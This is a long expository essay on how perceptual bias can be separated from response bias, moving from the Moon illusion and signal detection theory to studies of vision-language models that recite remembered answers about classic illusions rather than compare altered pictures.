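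A head-motion test could help decide between these possibilities, but it would need an artificial moon. The real Moon is so distant that its direction barely changes when the head moves, so it seems to travel along with people as they walk, whatever distance they perceive. An experimenter could shift the artificial moon's image as the viewer's head moves. For a head movement of 10 centimetres, a moon that looked 20 metres away would seem still if its image shifted by about half its own width, while one that looked 90 metres away would seem still if its image shifted by about an eighth of its width.

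### A shifted percept and a shifted cut-off

People can also lean towards an answer without inferring anything about the object. Psychologists often try to measure such leanings with *signal detection theory*, which dates from the 1950s. It separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one of the two answers.

Suppose a person sees one line at a time, either 5 or 7 centimetres long, and has to call it "short" or "long". Perception is noisy, so the apparent length of the same line varies from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 1.2 centimetres. The person says "long" whenever the line looks longer than a cut-off, which psychologists call the *criterion*. An unbiased person puts it halfway, at 6 centimetres.

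A *hit* is a long line that the person calls "long", and a *false alarm* is a short line that the person calls "long". With these numbers, about 80 per cent of the long lines produce hits and about 20 per cent of the short lines produce false alarms. Two measures summarise such results:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The first measure, pronounced "d-prime" and unrelated to the distance D′, is the gap between the average short percept and the average long one in units of noise. Here it is 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. The second measure is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between these averages, in the same units. It is 0 for an unbiased person and negative for someone who says "long" too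 readily.

A change in perception can alter c and leave d′ unchanged, although many researchers have assumed that it must show up in d′ and that a change in c alone must come from how people decide. Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated ten observers of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if its tails point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. Each simulated observer judged 1,000 lines. The tails changed the perceived length by 13 per cent up or down, and the cut-off stayed at 6 centimetres, so the bias was entirely perceptual. The standard analysis nevertheless showed a change in c and none in d′. It gave similar values when the researchers shifted the cut-off instead and left perception unaffected.

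Thirteen per cent of 6 centimetres is 0.78 centimetres, so one can compare an observer who sees every line as 0.78 centimetres longer than it is with one who sees the lines accurately but has lowered the cut-off by the same amount.

| Observer | Average look of the two lines (cm) | Cut-off (cm) | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 5 and 7 | 6 | 80% | 20% | 1.67 | 0 |
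| Sees lines as longer | 5.78 and 7.78 | 6 | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.65 |
| Has a lower cut-off | 5 and 7 | 5.22 | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.65 |

For both biased observers, the average long line looks 1.78 centimetres longer than the cut-off, and the average short line looks 0.22 centimetres shorter. These gaps and the amount of noise determine how often each answer occurs, so more trials would not tell the observers apart. Yet the observers differ in what they see. Only the observer with the lower cut-off ever calls a line "long" when it looks shorter than the midpoint, as it does when a line looks 5.5 centimetres long.

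The match is exact only if the illusion adds the same amount to both lines. If it stretched each line by 13 per cent, the long line would gain 0.91 centimetres and the short one 0.65, and d′ would rise to about 1.88. In principle, an experimenter could use this rise as a clue. But d′ would also rise if noise fell slightly, as it might if a person were a little more careful in one condition than in another.

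Witt and colleagues found the mistaken assumption in published research. When two identical discs move towards each other, meet and move apart, people can see them either pass through each other or bounce. A sound at the moment they meet makes people say "bounce" more often. One research team found that the sound changed c but not d′. They concluded that it affected decisions, and they saw no sign that it affected perception. But the results would have been the same if the sound had made all the discs look more as if they were bouncing.

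A higher d′ also does not prove that perception has changed. An experimenter could raise d′ by playing the sound only when the discs really bounce, because this would increase hits without adding false alarms. Paying people more for saying "bounce" on just those trials would have the same effect, even if the payment didn't change what they saw.

Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which a faint signal is either present or completely absent. An influence on how the signal looks cannot affect the empty trials, so it changes d′, and they suggest that c can be read as response bias. But c can change even if people keep the same cut-off for saying "yes", because the standard formula measures it from the midpoint between the averages for empty and signal trials, which moves when the signal looks stronger. The false-alarm rate is a safer guide to response bias. If people say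 "yes" on empty trials as often as before but detect more signals, they have probably not lowered their cut-off.

The Moon does not fit this exception. Viewers compare two Moons that are both plainly visible, and they may call one "nearer" because it looks nearer or because they are readier to give that answer. A survey in which 90 per cent of people say "closer" shows how strong the tendency is, but not what causes it.

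### Making the explanations predict different answers

Separating the explanations requires an experiment in which they lead to different results. Witt and colleagues recommend brain imaging, indirect measures, and designs that leave less room for biased decisions. Firestone and Scholl offer a more detailed checklist, written for a different dispute, about whether desires, emotions or physical effort change what people see. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects and argued that a few recurring problems could explain all the evidence.

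One test comes from art history. El Greco painted elongated figures, and some people supposed that an eye defect made the world look stretched to him. But the defect would have made his canvas look stretched too, so he would have had to paint figures with normal proportions to match what he saw. The elongation must therefore have another cause.

Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that people who think about their own unethical acts see the room as darker. In the original experiment, people rated the room's brightness with a number. Firestone and Scholl had participants choose a matching grey patch instead. If everything looked darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should cancel out. Participants who had thought about their unethical acts still chose darker patches, so the effect could not have come from how the room looked.

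Firestone and Scholl found a similar result with people who held a wide rod and judged the width of a doorway-like gap. The rod supposedly makes gaps look narrower, but people gave narrower estimates even when they answered by adjusting a second gap, which should have looked narrower too. Hackel and colleagues objected that people intended to walk through only the first gap, so only that one should have looked narrower. Firestone and Scholl replied that they had asked people to imagine walking through both. This answers the objection if imagining the walk is enough to produce the supposed effect, which the original researchers had also assumed.

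This reasoning suggests another explanation for the results when Moon viewers held a disc up against the sky. If the scenery at the horizon makes anything seen next to it look bigger, it would enlarge the disc along with the Moon. The match would then show no illusion even though the Moon still looked big. This explanation is less likely if the enlargement depends on apparent distance, because a disc at arm's length looks near wherever it is held.

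An experimenter can also reverse a display so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. People who know the Müller-Lyer drawing may say from memory that the line with outward tails looks longer. Suppose the experimenter draws that line 3 centimetres shorter than the other. If the outward tails make it look 0.78 centimetres longer, and the inward tails make the other line look 0.78 centimetres shorter, it will still look about 1.4 centimetres shorter than the other, and anyone who describes what they see will say so. Researchers have tested image-reading models in the same way. The test exposes recited answers, but it can't show whether outward tails shift people's cut-off for saying "long", because they could do so in the new drawing too.

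### Asking differently and controlling what people know

The wording of the question sometimes determines whether non-visual factors affect the report. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. A follow-up asked one group how far away the target "visually appears" and another how far away they felt it was, taking non-visual factors into account. Only the second group showed the effect. The instruction seems to have changed the weight a in Gogel and Da Silva's equation. It may also have let people guess what the experimenter was looking for, and it relies on people being able to separate how far away the target looks from how far away they feel it is.

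Another experiment avoided that by removing the reason for the inference. People who threw darts badly tended to judge the target as smaller. When the researchers told them beforehand that the darts were faulty, the link between performance and reported size disappeared. Firestone and Scholl conclude that people had been blaming the target for their misses.

Knowledge can also affect how easily people recognise something, without changing how it looks. In one experiment, people saw words and non-words for about a twentieth of a second and recognised moral words more accurately than other words. The researchers thought moral words were easier to see. Firestone and Scholl found an advantage of 3.9 per cent for moral words, but also 4.3 per cent for words about transport and 8.6 per cent for words about clothing. Since clothing has no special moral importance, a simpler explanation is that related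 words bring each other to mind. After reading "blouse", a person needs less information from the screen to recognise "dress".

The colour of familiar objects is a harder case. Researchers have reported that people judge a grey picture of a banana to be more than 20 per cent yellow, apparently because they know bananas are yellow. Firestone and Scholl invite readers to look at such a picture and predict that they will see no yellow, although a tint that strong should be easy to notice. The challenge is fair, but the reader's answer is also a report, and a reader who has just learned that the picture is grey has a good reason to say "grey".

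Controls can test whether knowledge affects a report at all. In a demonstration by Levin and Banaji, a photograph of a Black face looks darker than one of a White face, even though both have the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs until most people thought the faces were of the same race, or even the same person. These people still judged the picture made from the Black face to be darker. The pattern of light and shade must therefore contribute to the effect, although race could also contribute when the photographs are sharp.

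Levin and colleagues replied that people could still identify the races better than chance when they had to choose between "Black" and "White". Firestone and Scholl then showed 100 people a plain black square and a plain white square and asked them to tell the squares apart by race. All 100 labelled the black square "African-American" and the white one "Caucasian". When a question allows only two answers, people may all give the same one without having seen what it describes.

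### People who guess the purpose

Participants may also adjust their answers to what they think the experimenter wants. Psychologists call the cues that prompt this *demand characteristics*. A much-discussed example began with a report that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. Someone who is told to put on a backpack for no stated reason and then judge a hill can easily guess the hypothesis.

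Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, persuaded some participants that the backpack had another purpose. These participants' estimates were no different from those of people without a backpack. The highest estimates came from participants who had received no such explanation, guessed that the backpack was meant to affect them, and thought it had. In a later experiment, more than three quarters of the people who wore an unexplained backpack guessed its purpose.

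The same thing seems to happen with judgements of distance, which are closer to the Moon case. In *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort*, Russell and Durgin (2008) found that a heavy backpack had no effect on distance estimates when they described it as part of the virtual-reality equipment. When they drew attention to its weight, only the women gave larger estimates. Russell and Durgin had predicted this difference from an earlier experiment, which makes it more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. The difference also suggests that compliance may depend on who is asking and who is answering.

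Some researchers dispute these methods. Balcetis and Cole argued that a cover story replaces one set of expectations with another. Firestone and Scholl answered that the new expectations would have to lower people's estimates by exactly as much as the backpack had raised them, which seems unlikely. Clore and Proffitt argued that people might guess the study's purpose only when the experimenter questions them afterwards. Firestone and Scholl argued that this makes the check stricter, because an effect is more convincing if it persists among people who never guess the purpose, even when asked.

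Sorting people by their guesses can also confuse cause and effect. Guessing the purpose might lead someone to report a steeper hill, but someone to whom the hill really looked steeper would also have good reason to suspect that the backpack mattered. A cover story avoids this problem because the experimenter decides who hears it.

Replacing words with actions doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Some researchers measure perceived distance by having people throw a beanbag at an object, assuming that a throw bypasses judgement. Firestone and Scholl compare this to looking in a car's convex passenger-side mirror, which makes things look farther away than they are. A driver might see something as 20 feet away, know that it is only 15 feet away, and throw a ball 15 feet. Kaufman's halfway settings are also actions that judgement could influence, although his participants had expected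 the opposite result.

The head-motion procedure is harder to influence, because people would have to convert a belief about distance into the right amount of apparent movement. Firestone and Scholl also recommend tasks in which success depends on how things look, such as finding a target among similar shapes.

### An effect that survives the warning

The best reply to Firestone and Scholl comes from a Pong-like computer game in which players try to block a moving ball with a paddle. Players tend to say the ball moves faster when their paddle is small. Witt, Tenhundfeld and Tymoski (2017), in *Is There a Chastity Belt on Perception?*, tested whether this depends on players guessing the hypothesis. Sixteen people played with paddles about 2 and 9 centimetres tall and said after each attempt whether the ball's speed was closer to a slow example or a fast one. They blocked 45 per cent of the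 balls with the small paddle and 92 per cent with the large one. The speed at which they were equally likely to say "slow" or "fast" was 41.4 centimetres per second with the small paddle and 45.1 with the large one, so the same ball seemed faster with the small paddle.

Twelve of the players did not mention paddle size when the researchers asked what the experiment was about. Their difference was 3.7 centimetres per second, about the same as the whole group's. Eight of the twelve still did not mention it when asked which factors the researchers thought might affect speed, and the difference for those eight was 3.2 centimetres per second.

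In a second experiment, the researchers told 17 new players about the effect and asked them to resist it and report how the ball appeared. The difference was still 2.9 centimetres per second, not reliably smaller than before. Players in the first experiment had also reported faster balls on a red background than on a blue one, but this colour effect disappeared among the warned players. If the colour effect was a response bias, as the researchers assume, the warning was strong enough to remove at least one such bias.

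These experiments make it hard to attribute the Pong effect to players who wanted to please the experimenter. They do less to rule out that players sincerely judged the ball to be faster without seeing it as faster. Someone who has just missed a ball may conclude that it must have been fast without thinking about the paddle, and a warning about paddle size might not prevent this. The dart experiment suggests a way to test this possibility. Players could learn beforehand that the small paddle is faulty and sometimes lets balls through, so that a miss no longer implies a fast ball.

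In another paper, Witt argued that four effects in which a person's ability to act appears to change what they see, including the Pong effect, pass every item on Firestone and Scholl's checklist. Collier and Lawson (2018) disputed this, so researchers using the same checklist still disagree about which effects pass it.

Another test is to tell people which of their answers were wrong, which should weaken an answering habit. King (2016), in *What you see and what you are told*, gave participants feedback during a task of this kind and found that it did not reduce the effect. That counts against a simple response bias. A reduction would have been harder to interpret, since people can learn to correct their answers even when their percept has not changed. Drivers, for example, learn to allow for a convex mirror even though the car behind still looks farther away than it is.

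## Image-reading models shown classic illusions

The Müller-Lyer drawing appears in many textbooks and on many web pages, usually with an explanation that the two lines are equal but the one with outward tails looks longer. If a vision-language model that has learned from such pages answers that the lines are equal, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised the drawing and repeated what people write about it.

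Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the drawing so that one line really is longer and the remembered answer is wrong.

### Ordinary pictures mistaken for illusions

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on lookalikes of ten well-known illusions with the trick removed, which Ullman called "illusion-illusions". One showed Müller-Lyer arrows with shafts of plainly different lengths, and another showed an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. The models answered a simple question about each lookalike, such as which line is longer. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, treated most of the lookalikes as illusions. They did so for all or nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion".

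The same three models also described some of the control pictures as illusions, although Ullman had drawn these only to check that the models could answer the question. The other five models made this mistake less often, but they did badly on every kind of picture. The experiment used only one lookalike per illusion, so it shows that the error exists but not how common it is.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, six illusions in their original form and in modified versions that reversed the correct answer. All five models could name the original figures and give the usual question and answer for each. Over both versions, they answered 50.87 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but they were right on only 23.74 per cent of the modified pictures. Half the pictures were originals, so the models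 must have been right on about 78 per cent of those. Random guessing would give a similar overall score but about 50 per cent on each version, so the difference between versions shows a strong lean towards the well-known answer.

Models also lean toward what they already know when shown familiar things that are not illusions. When Vo and colleagues added a leg to pictures of birds and mammals, the models counted the legs correctly about 2 per cent of the time. *CounterCount* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6 per cent on ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on altered ones. Most wrong answers gave the usual number. People scored close to 100 per cent.

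*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) attributes the errors on illusions to imbalanced training data. Nearly every illusion-like picture in that data is a genuine illusion, so the model learns to treat any picture that looks like an illusion as one. Pictures of dogs are just as one-sided, since almost all show dogs with four legs.

### Inverting the illusion

A model may also answer wrongly because it cannot see the change. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a benchmark called VI-Probe to separate poor vision from recall. It covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, with four main kinds of picture for each. In the case of the Müller-Lyer illusion, these are:

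- the original, with equal lines and the usual tails
- the inverted version, with the tails still there but one line really longer, at ten different strengths
- a control for the original, with equal lines and no tails
- a control for the inverted version, with unequal lines and no tails

The researchers asked whether the two lines were equal and, separately, whether they were different. They counted a model as correct only if it got both questions right, so a model that always said "yes" would score zero. This scoring does not catch a model that always favours "equal", because it would answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and be right on every original illusion.

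GPT-5 was right on 91.72 per cent of the originals and 4.45 per cent of the inverted pictures. On the controls, it scored 96.55 per cent when the things to be compared were the same and 52.24 per cent when they differed. GPT-5 therefore missed many real differences even in plain pictures, but missed far more when the picture looked like an illusion. Sun and colleagues summarise this with a ratio, R:

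R = |originals − inverted| ÷ |original controls − inverted controls|

For GPT-5, this ratio is 87.27 ÷ 44.31, or 1.97, so its accuracy fell about twice as far with the tails and other elements that produce the illusions as without them.

It seems unlikely that GPT-5 scored 4.45 per cent because it faithfully reported an illusion it saw. In a person, the tails can cancel a real difference, so that a short line with outward tails looks equal to a longer line with inward ones. But this would happen only near one strength, and GPT-5's score is an average over ten. The researchers also measured how strong a change has to be before people reliably notice it, and many of the models kept their original answer far beyond that point.

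Other models failed in different ways. The table gives percentages of correct answers for six of the 15 models in VI-Probe.

| Model | Originals | Inverted | Original controls | Inverted controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93 | 15.55 | 89.31 | 24.17 | 0.96 |
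| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues interpret an R well above 1 as memory overriding vision, an R near 1 as competition between the two, and a low R as a limit on vision. The last interpretation fits Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which rarely detected a real difference even in the plain controls, but not Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's R is also low, yet it detected more of the real differences in the controls than GPT-5 did, and it did slightly better on inverted illusions than on the originals.

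The evidence for competition in Claude Opus 4.1 is also weak. Opus scored about 21 percentage points lower on the originals than on their controls, and about 22 points lower on the inverted pictures than on theirs. Competition between memory and vision might cause these drops, but so might clutter that made every comparison harder. R can also reflect a response bias towards "equal", which would raise scores on both kinds of original and lower them on both kinds of inverted picture. Looking at all four scores is therefore safer than looking at R alone.

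Sun and colleagues found stronger evidence of recall in GPT-5 when they removed the lines and left only the tails. When asked whether the two lines were equal, GPT-5 always gave the same answer as it had for the original drawing. It did the same with the Ebbinghaus illusion when the two central circles were removed. The models had to answer "yes" or "no", so they couldn't say that there was nothing to compare. People in the same position also give odd answers, as Firestone and Scholl found when they asked about the race of a black and a white square. But a forced choice doesn't explain why GPT-5 always chose the well-known answer. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it 64 per cent of the time when the lines were missing and never when the circles were missing.

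### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore their prior knowledge and judge only by what they could see. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on inverted pictures from 1.98 to 65.95 per cent but lowered its accuracy on originals from 98.35 to 14.05 per cent. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 could already see the differences, and that the instruction switched it from recall to visual analysis without letting it combine the two.

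GPT-5 got so many of the originals wrong, which is strange if it was really analysing them. With the same instruction, it was still right on every control that showed equal lines or circles, so the tails or surrounding circles must have affected its answers. A person following this instruction would also say that the lines in the Müller-Lyer drawing were unequal, because they look unequal. GPT-5 may likewise have reported how the lines looked to it, or it may have recognised the drawing and switched from the remembered fact, that the lines are equal, to the remembered appearance, that one looks longer. VI-Probe can't distinguish these explanations because it scores answers only against the true lengths.

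For a competition based on VI-Probe, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited each picture to weaken its illusion before showing it to Claude Opus 4.6 (*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*). When the task was to compare two circles, they removed the surroundings and laid a mirror image of one circle over the other, so that a difference in size appeared as a ring. With these edits, tailored instructions and a vote among five answers, accuracy on a sample of 63 pictures rose from 62.75 to 98.41 per cent. The edits did part of the comparison, so the gain does not show how well the model could compare the circles by itself.

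Directing a model to the relevant part of a picture does not always improve its answers. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on altered pictures of ordinary things. GPT-5 was right on 78.3 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 46.7 per cent of the altered ones. The prompts mentioned the usual fact first, which may have encouraged the errors. Cropping the picture to the altered part raised GPT-5's score by 4.5 points, and a zoomed view raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. For the six open models, neither change raised accuracy by more than half a point on average.

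### Asking how a picture looks

The questions in all these experiments were about facts. To find out whether a person's report is faithful to their percept, a researcher would ask how the picture looks. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both which of two circles *is* bigger and which *appears* bigger. They used 14 genuine illusions and 14 fake ones, in which the circle that appeared bigger really was bigger.

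The models seemed to distinguish how a picture looked from what it showed when the illusions were genuine, but they failed on most of the fakes. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75 per cent of the genuine illusions and Claude 3.5 for 60.7 per cent. The most common answers from 52 people were both correct for 62.5 per cent. The researchers then tested each model on fakes of the illusions it had got fully right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 14.3 per cent of these fakes, and Claude for none. The models usually replied that one circle appeared bigger but that both were the same size. People's most common answers were correct for every fake.

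When the researchers removed the surrounding circles and similar elements, GPT-4o made this mistake less often, but Claude made it nearly as often as before. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the models to give the figure's actual features regardless of how it appeared, which suggests that the appearance and the actual features would differ. So a model can give different answers about how a picture looks and how it is, even when nothing in the picture would make them differ.

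### The instruction ladder

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, studied the contrast between "looks" and "is" more thoroughly. Watanabe drew 25 classic illusions in new colours, sizes and layouts and asked about each picture in eight ways. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, the wordings were roughly these:

| Wording | What Watanabe told the model | Question |
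|---|---|---|
| False fact | The line that usually looks shorter is in fact slightly longer | Which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Nothing | Which looks longer? |
| Warning | Don't be fooled by appearances | Which looks longer? |
| Physical fact | Nothing | Which is actually longer? |
| Illusion | This is an illusion | Which looks longer? |
| Kind | This is an illusion of length | Which looks longer? |
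| Name | This is the Müller-Lyer illusion | Which looks longer? |
| Truth | The lines are the same length | Which looks longer? |

Each illusion came in a normal form, a reversed form, and a control without the elements that produce the effect. In the reversed Müller-Lyer drawing, the two lines swap tails, so the other line should look longer. Four drawings of each form made 300 pictures. Watanabe wrote three versions of each of the eight wordings and asked every question 16 times. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without "thinking", which lets a model write out some reasoning before it answers. This gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 × 4, or 460,800 answers.

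The models usually gave the illusion answer when Watanabe asked how the picture looked, but almost never when Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent for other illusions. For questions about appearance, telling the models that the picture was an illusion, or naming the illusion or its kind, made no difference, and they still gave the illusion answer after Watanabe had told them the truth. Only a warning reduced these answers.

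These percentages could be misleading, because a phrase like "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to pick a line, and some models may prefer to say "top". Watanabe therefore also calculated a measure of direction, D, from the answers that named a side:

D = answers naming the illusion side ÷ answers naming either side

Suppose a model names a line 100 times for normal drawings, where the top line should look longer because of its outward tails, and 100 times for reversed drawings, where the bottom line should. If it always answers "top", it names the line with outward tails 100 times out of 200, so D is 0.5. If it names the line with outward tails 90 times for the normal drawings and 80 times for the reversed ones, D is 170 ÷ 200, or 0.85.

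That is the average D for Sonnet with thinking after it was told the truth (95 per cent confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96). The average was 0.81 with the neutral wording, so stating the truth did not weaken the effect.

| Model | Illusion answers to "is actually" | Illusion answers to "looks", after the truth | D, after the truth | Illusions where the answers followed the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
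| Haiku 5.5 | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5 with thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Without thinking, Haiku gave the illusion answer 71 per cent of the time, but its choice of side hardly depended on the tails and similar elements. Without D, the 71 per cent rate could therefore make Haiku seem highly susceptible to illusions. Its average was 0.55, but results varied widely between figures. Haiku nearly always named the illusion side for a pair of tabletops drawn in perspective and the wrong side for a colour-contrast illusion.

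D applies to the 13 illusions that involve comparing two things. The other 12 have yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lines in a drawing look parallel. For these, Watanabe took the share of illusion answers on the illusions and subtracted the share on the controls. The difference for Sonnet with thinking was 0.33 after the truth, so the effect was real but smaller. The last column of the table counts illusions of both kinds.

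Watanabe also checked whether the models could see small differences. For 11 of the illusions, half of the controls contained a real difference of 10 per cent, such as between the lengths of two lines. With the neutral wording, Haiku without thinking picked the larger side 77 per cent of the time, and the other three settings did so at least 99 per cent of the time. The models' illusion answers are therefore unlikely to come from a complete inability to judge lengths or shades.

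In this check, the pictures with a real difference had no tails or similar elements, and the two things were equal wherever those elements were present. A model that recognised the illusion and recited "they are actually the same" would have been right on every picture with those elements, so the very low rate of illusion answers to the "actually" question doesn't show that the models compared anything. In VI-Probe, GPT-5 was also right on most of the originals, but it was wrong on nearly all the pictures that combined such elements with a real difference. Sonnet 5.5 may do better on such pictures, but the instruction ladder does not test this.

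On the controls, Sonnet usually named the line that Watanabe had falsely called longer. On the illusions, it usually named the other line, which the illusion favours. Something about the illusions therefore outweighed a statement that Sonnet would otherwise have followed. Haiku without thinking tended to contradict the false statement even on the controls, so its result is less informative.

### Figures that the models only recognised

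For five of the figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the controls about as often as to the illusions. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three discs, each with a wedge cut out, make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. In the control, the wedges face outwards and the triangle should disappear, but the models still reported one 90 to 100 per cent of the time. They also called the control for the Fraser spiral a spiral, and described the controls for the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, two figures that seem to move, as moving or shimmering. In a check before the main experiment, the illusion's name and typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models answered.

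The fifth illusion was the rotating snakes, a pattern of coloured rings that seem to turn. In all four settings, the answer was usually that the control was turning too. But Watanabe also asked which way the rings turned, and the direction people see depends on the order of the light and dark patches. With the neutral wording, Sonnet with thinking gave the expected direction almost every time (D = 0.99). Haiku gave the same direction whichever way the patches ran, so only Haiku seems to have relied on recognition alone.

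Ullman found that models mistake ordinary pictures for illusions when they answer questions of fact. Watanabe's controls show that models make the same mistake when asked how a picture looks. When a model says that the control for the Ouchi pattern appears to move, the answer probably comes from stored knowledge of the famous pattern.

### Two explanations for a "looks" answer

The remaining figures are harder to explain, because the models' answers changed when the picture did. Watanabe leaves open whether the models encode the pictures much as people see them or have learned how people describe them.

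If the encoding is illusion-like, the model's activations represent the line with outward tails as longer, and "The top line looks longer" faithfully reports the model's percept even though the lines are equal. This is plausible because image-processing networks that produce no language have reproduced several classic illusions, as Shinozaki and colleagues note. The new drawings and reversed versions also rule out the simplest kind of recall, in which the model has memorised that the top line is the answer.

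But they don't rule out a learned rule. A model might encode the two lines as equal, detect which one has outward tails, and apply the description "the line with outward tails looks longer". It would need only the position of the tails to give the right answer for a new drawing and to change its answer when the tails swapped places, and D would be close to 1.

Telling the model that the lines are equal doesn't separate the explanations either. If one line still looks longer to people after they measure both, that is good evidence of a percept, because measuring should have corrected a mere belief about the lengths. But models learn a description of the Müller-Lyer drawing that already includes the truth, since people write that the lines are the same length even though one looks longer. In the final wording, Watanabe states the first half of this sentence and asks for the second, so a model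 that remembered the sentence could give the same answer as before.

A model's answer about how something looks can therefore come from stored knowledge, as can its answer about how something is. People who are asked how something looks can set aside what they know and describe what they see, but the same question may only lead a model from one remembered fact to another. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 seem to have done this with the fake illusions, where they repeated the usual description of how the figure looks and how it is, although one half was false.

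The question also does not specify who is looking. A model could reasonably take "Which line looks longer?" to mean "Which line looks longer to people?" and answer from what it has learned about them. That answer would correctly predict what people see, but it would not show how the model encoded the picture. Shinozaki and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking how the figure appeared "subjectively to you", but the models still answered as if they were describing the famous illusion.

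If the model encodes the lines as equal but answers that one looks longer, this is a different kind of override from calling the stick in water "straight". The answer would be right about how the drawing looks to people but wrong about the model's own percept. When asked about the lines' actual lengths, the model would answer that they are equal, which matches both the drawing and the percept.

The results for individual illusions don't clearly favour either explanation. The Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make the upper of two equal bars look longer, is one of the best known, so a model that relied on descriptions should do well on it. Sonnet's D for this figure was about 0.5 in every condition that Watanabe lists. That might mean Sonnet does not encode the illusion and cannot apply the description. But Sonnet would also get a D of 0.5 if it had learned "the upper bar looks longer"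 and repeated this when the converging lines pointed the other way.

The rotating snakes fit poorly with the idea of an illusion-like encoding. A model that receives a single still picture has no obvious way to register movement, so Sonnet may have worked out the direction from a rule about light and dark patches. With the neutral wording, thinking raised its D from 0.61 to 0.99, as expected if it had to reason to the answer. But after being told the truth, it reached 0.94 without thinking.

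A model would be less likely to rely on recall if nobody had described the picture before. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new pictures that resemble a duck from one angle and a rabbit from another, and showed them to five models from the LLaVA family. For 37 to 44 of the pictures, depending on the model, the preferred answer switched from one animal to the other at a particular angle as the researchers rotated the picture. A hint that the animal's name began with "r" made "rabbit" more likely, but had almost no effect when the picture showed only a duck.

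Memory of the famous duck-rabbit cannot easily explain these results, so a model's report can depend on the picture even when words also influence it. But a duck-rabbit picture has two acceptable interpretations, whereas the Müller-Lyer illusion makes people misjudge a length. A model could recognise a duck in a new picture without encoding equal lines as unequal.

A better test would combine the tails with a real difference in length and ask which line *looks* longer. Researchers could gradually shorten the line with outward tails until the model said the other line looked longer. If the tails distort the model's encoding, its answer should switch when the real difference outweighs the distortion, and longer tails should gradually move the switching point, as they would in a person. A model that only applies the description of the illusion would have no reason to switch at any such point,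 although it might have learned that very large differences are visible despite the tails. Watanabe's drawing program could produce these pictures because it can already vary the length and angle of the tails. Researchers could also check for distortion without relying on the model's answers by reading the lengths of the two lines from its activations, and then compare those lengths with its answers.

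## What a model holds inside when its answer and its image disagree

If a model calls a blue banana yellow, researchers can examine the activations behind the answer and check whether they distinguish a blue banana from a yellow one. Researchers who study the Moon illusion have only indirect versions of this check. In *The representation of perceived angular size in human primary visual cortex*, Murray, Boyaci and Kersten (2006) scanned five people as they looked at the two equal spheres in a hallway. The activity from the sphere that looked larger reached about 20 per cent farther across the brain's map of the visual field. *The Moon Illusion and Size–Distance Scaling* (2014) tested the Moon illusion itself in a virtual landscape and linked it to increased activity in later visual areas. These scans show where activity changes with apparent size but not how far away the Moon looks to one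 viewer, and the researchers could not overwrite the activity to see whether the viewer's answer changed.

### Blue bananas called yellow

Much of the evidence on models comes from Visual-Counterfact, a set of altered pictures that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built for *Pixels Versus Priors*. They changed the hue of objects with a well-known colour to an unlikely one in photographs, keeping the texture and shading. They also made pictures that reverse the usual relative sizes of two objects, for example by showing a fly bigger than a strawberry. The set has 575 colour pairs and 877 size pairs.

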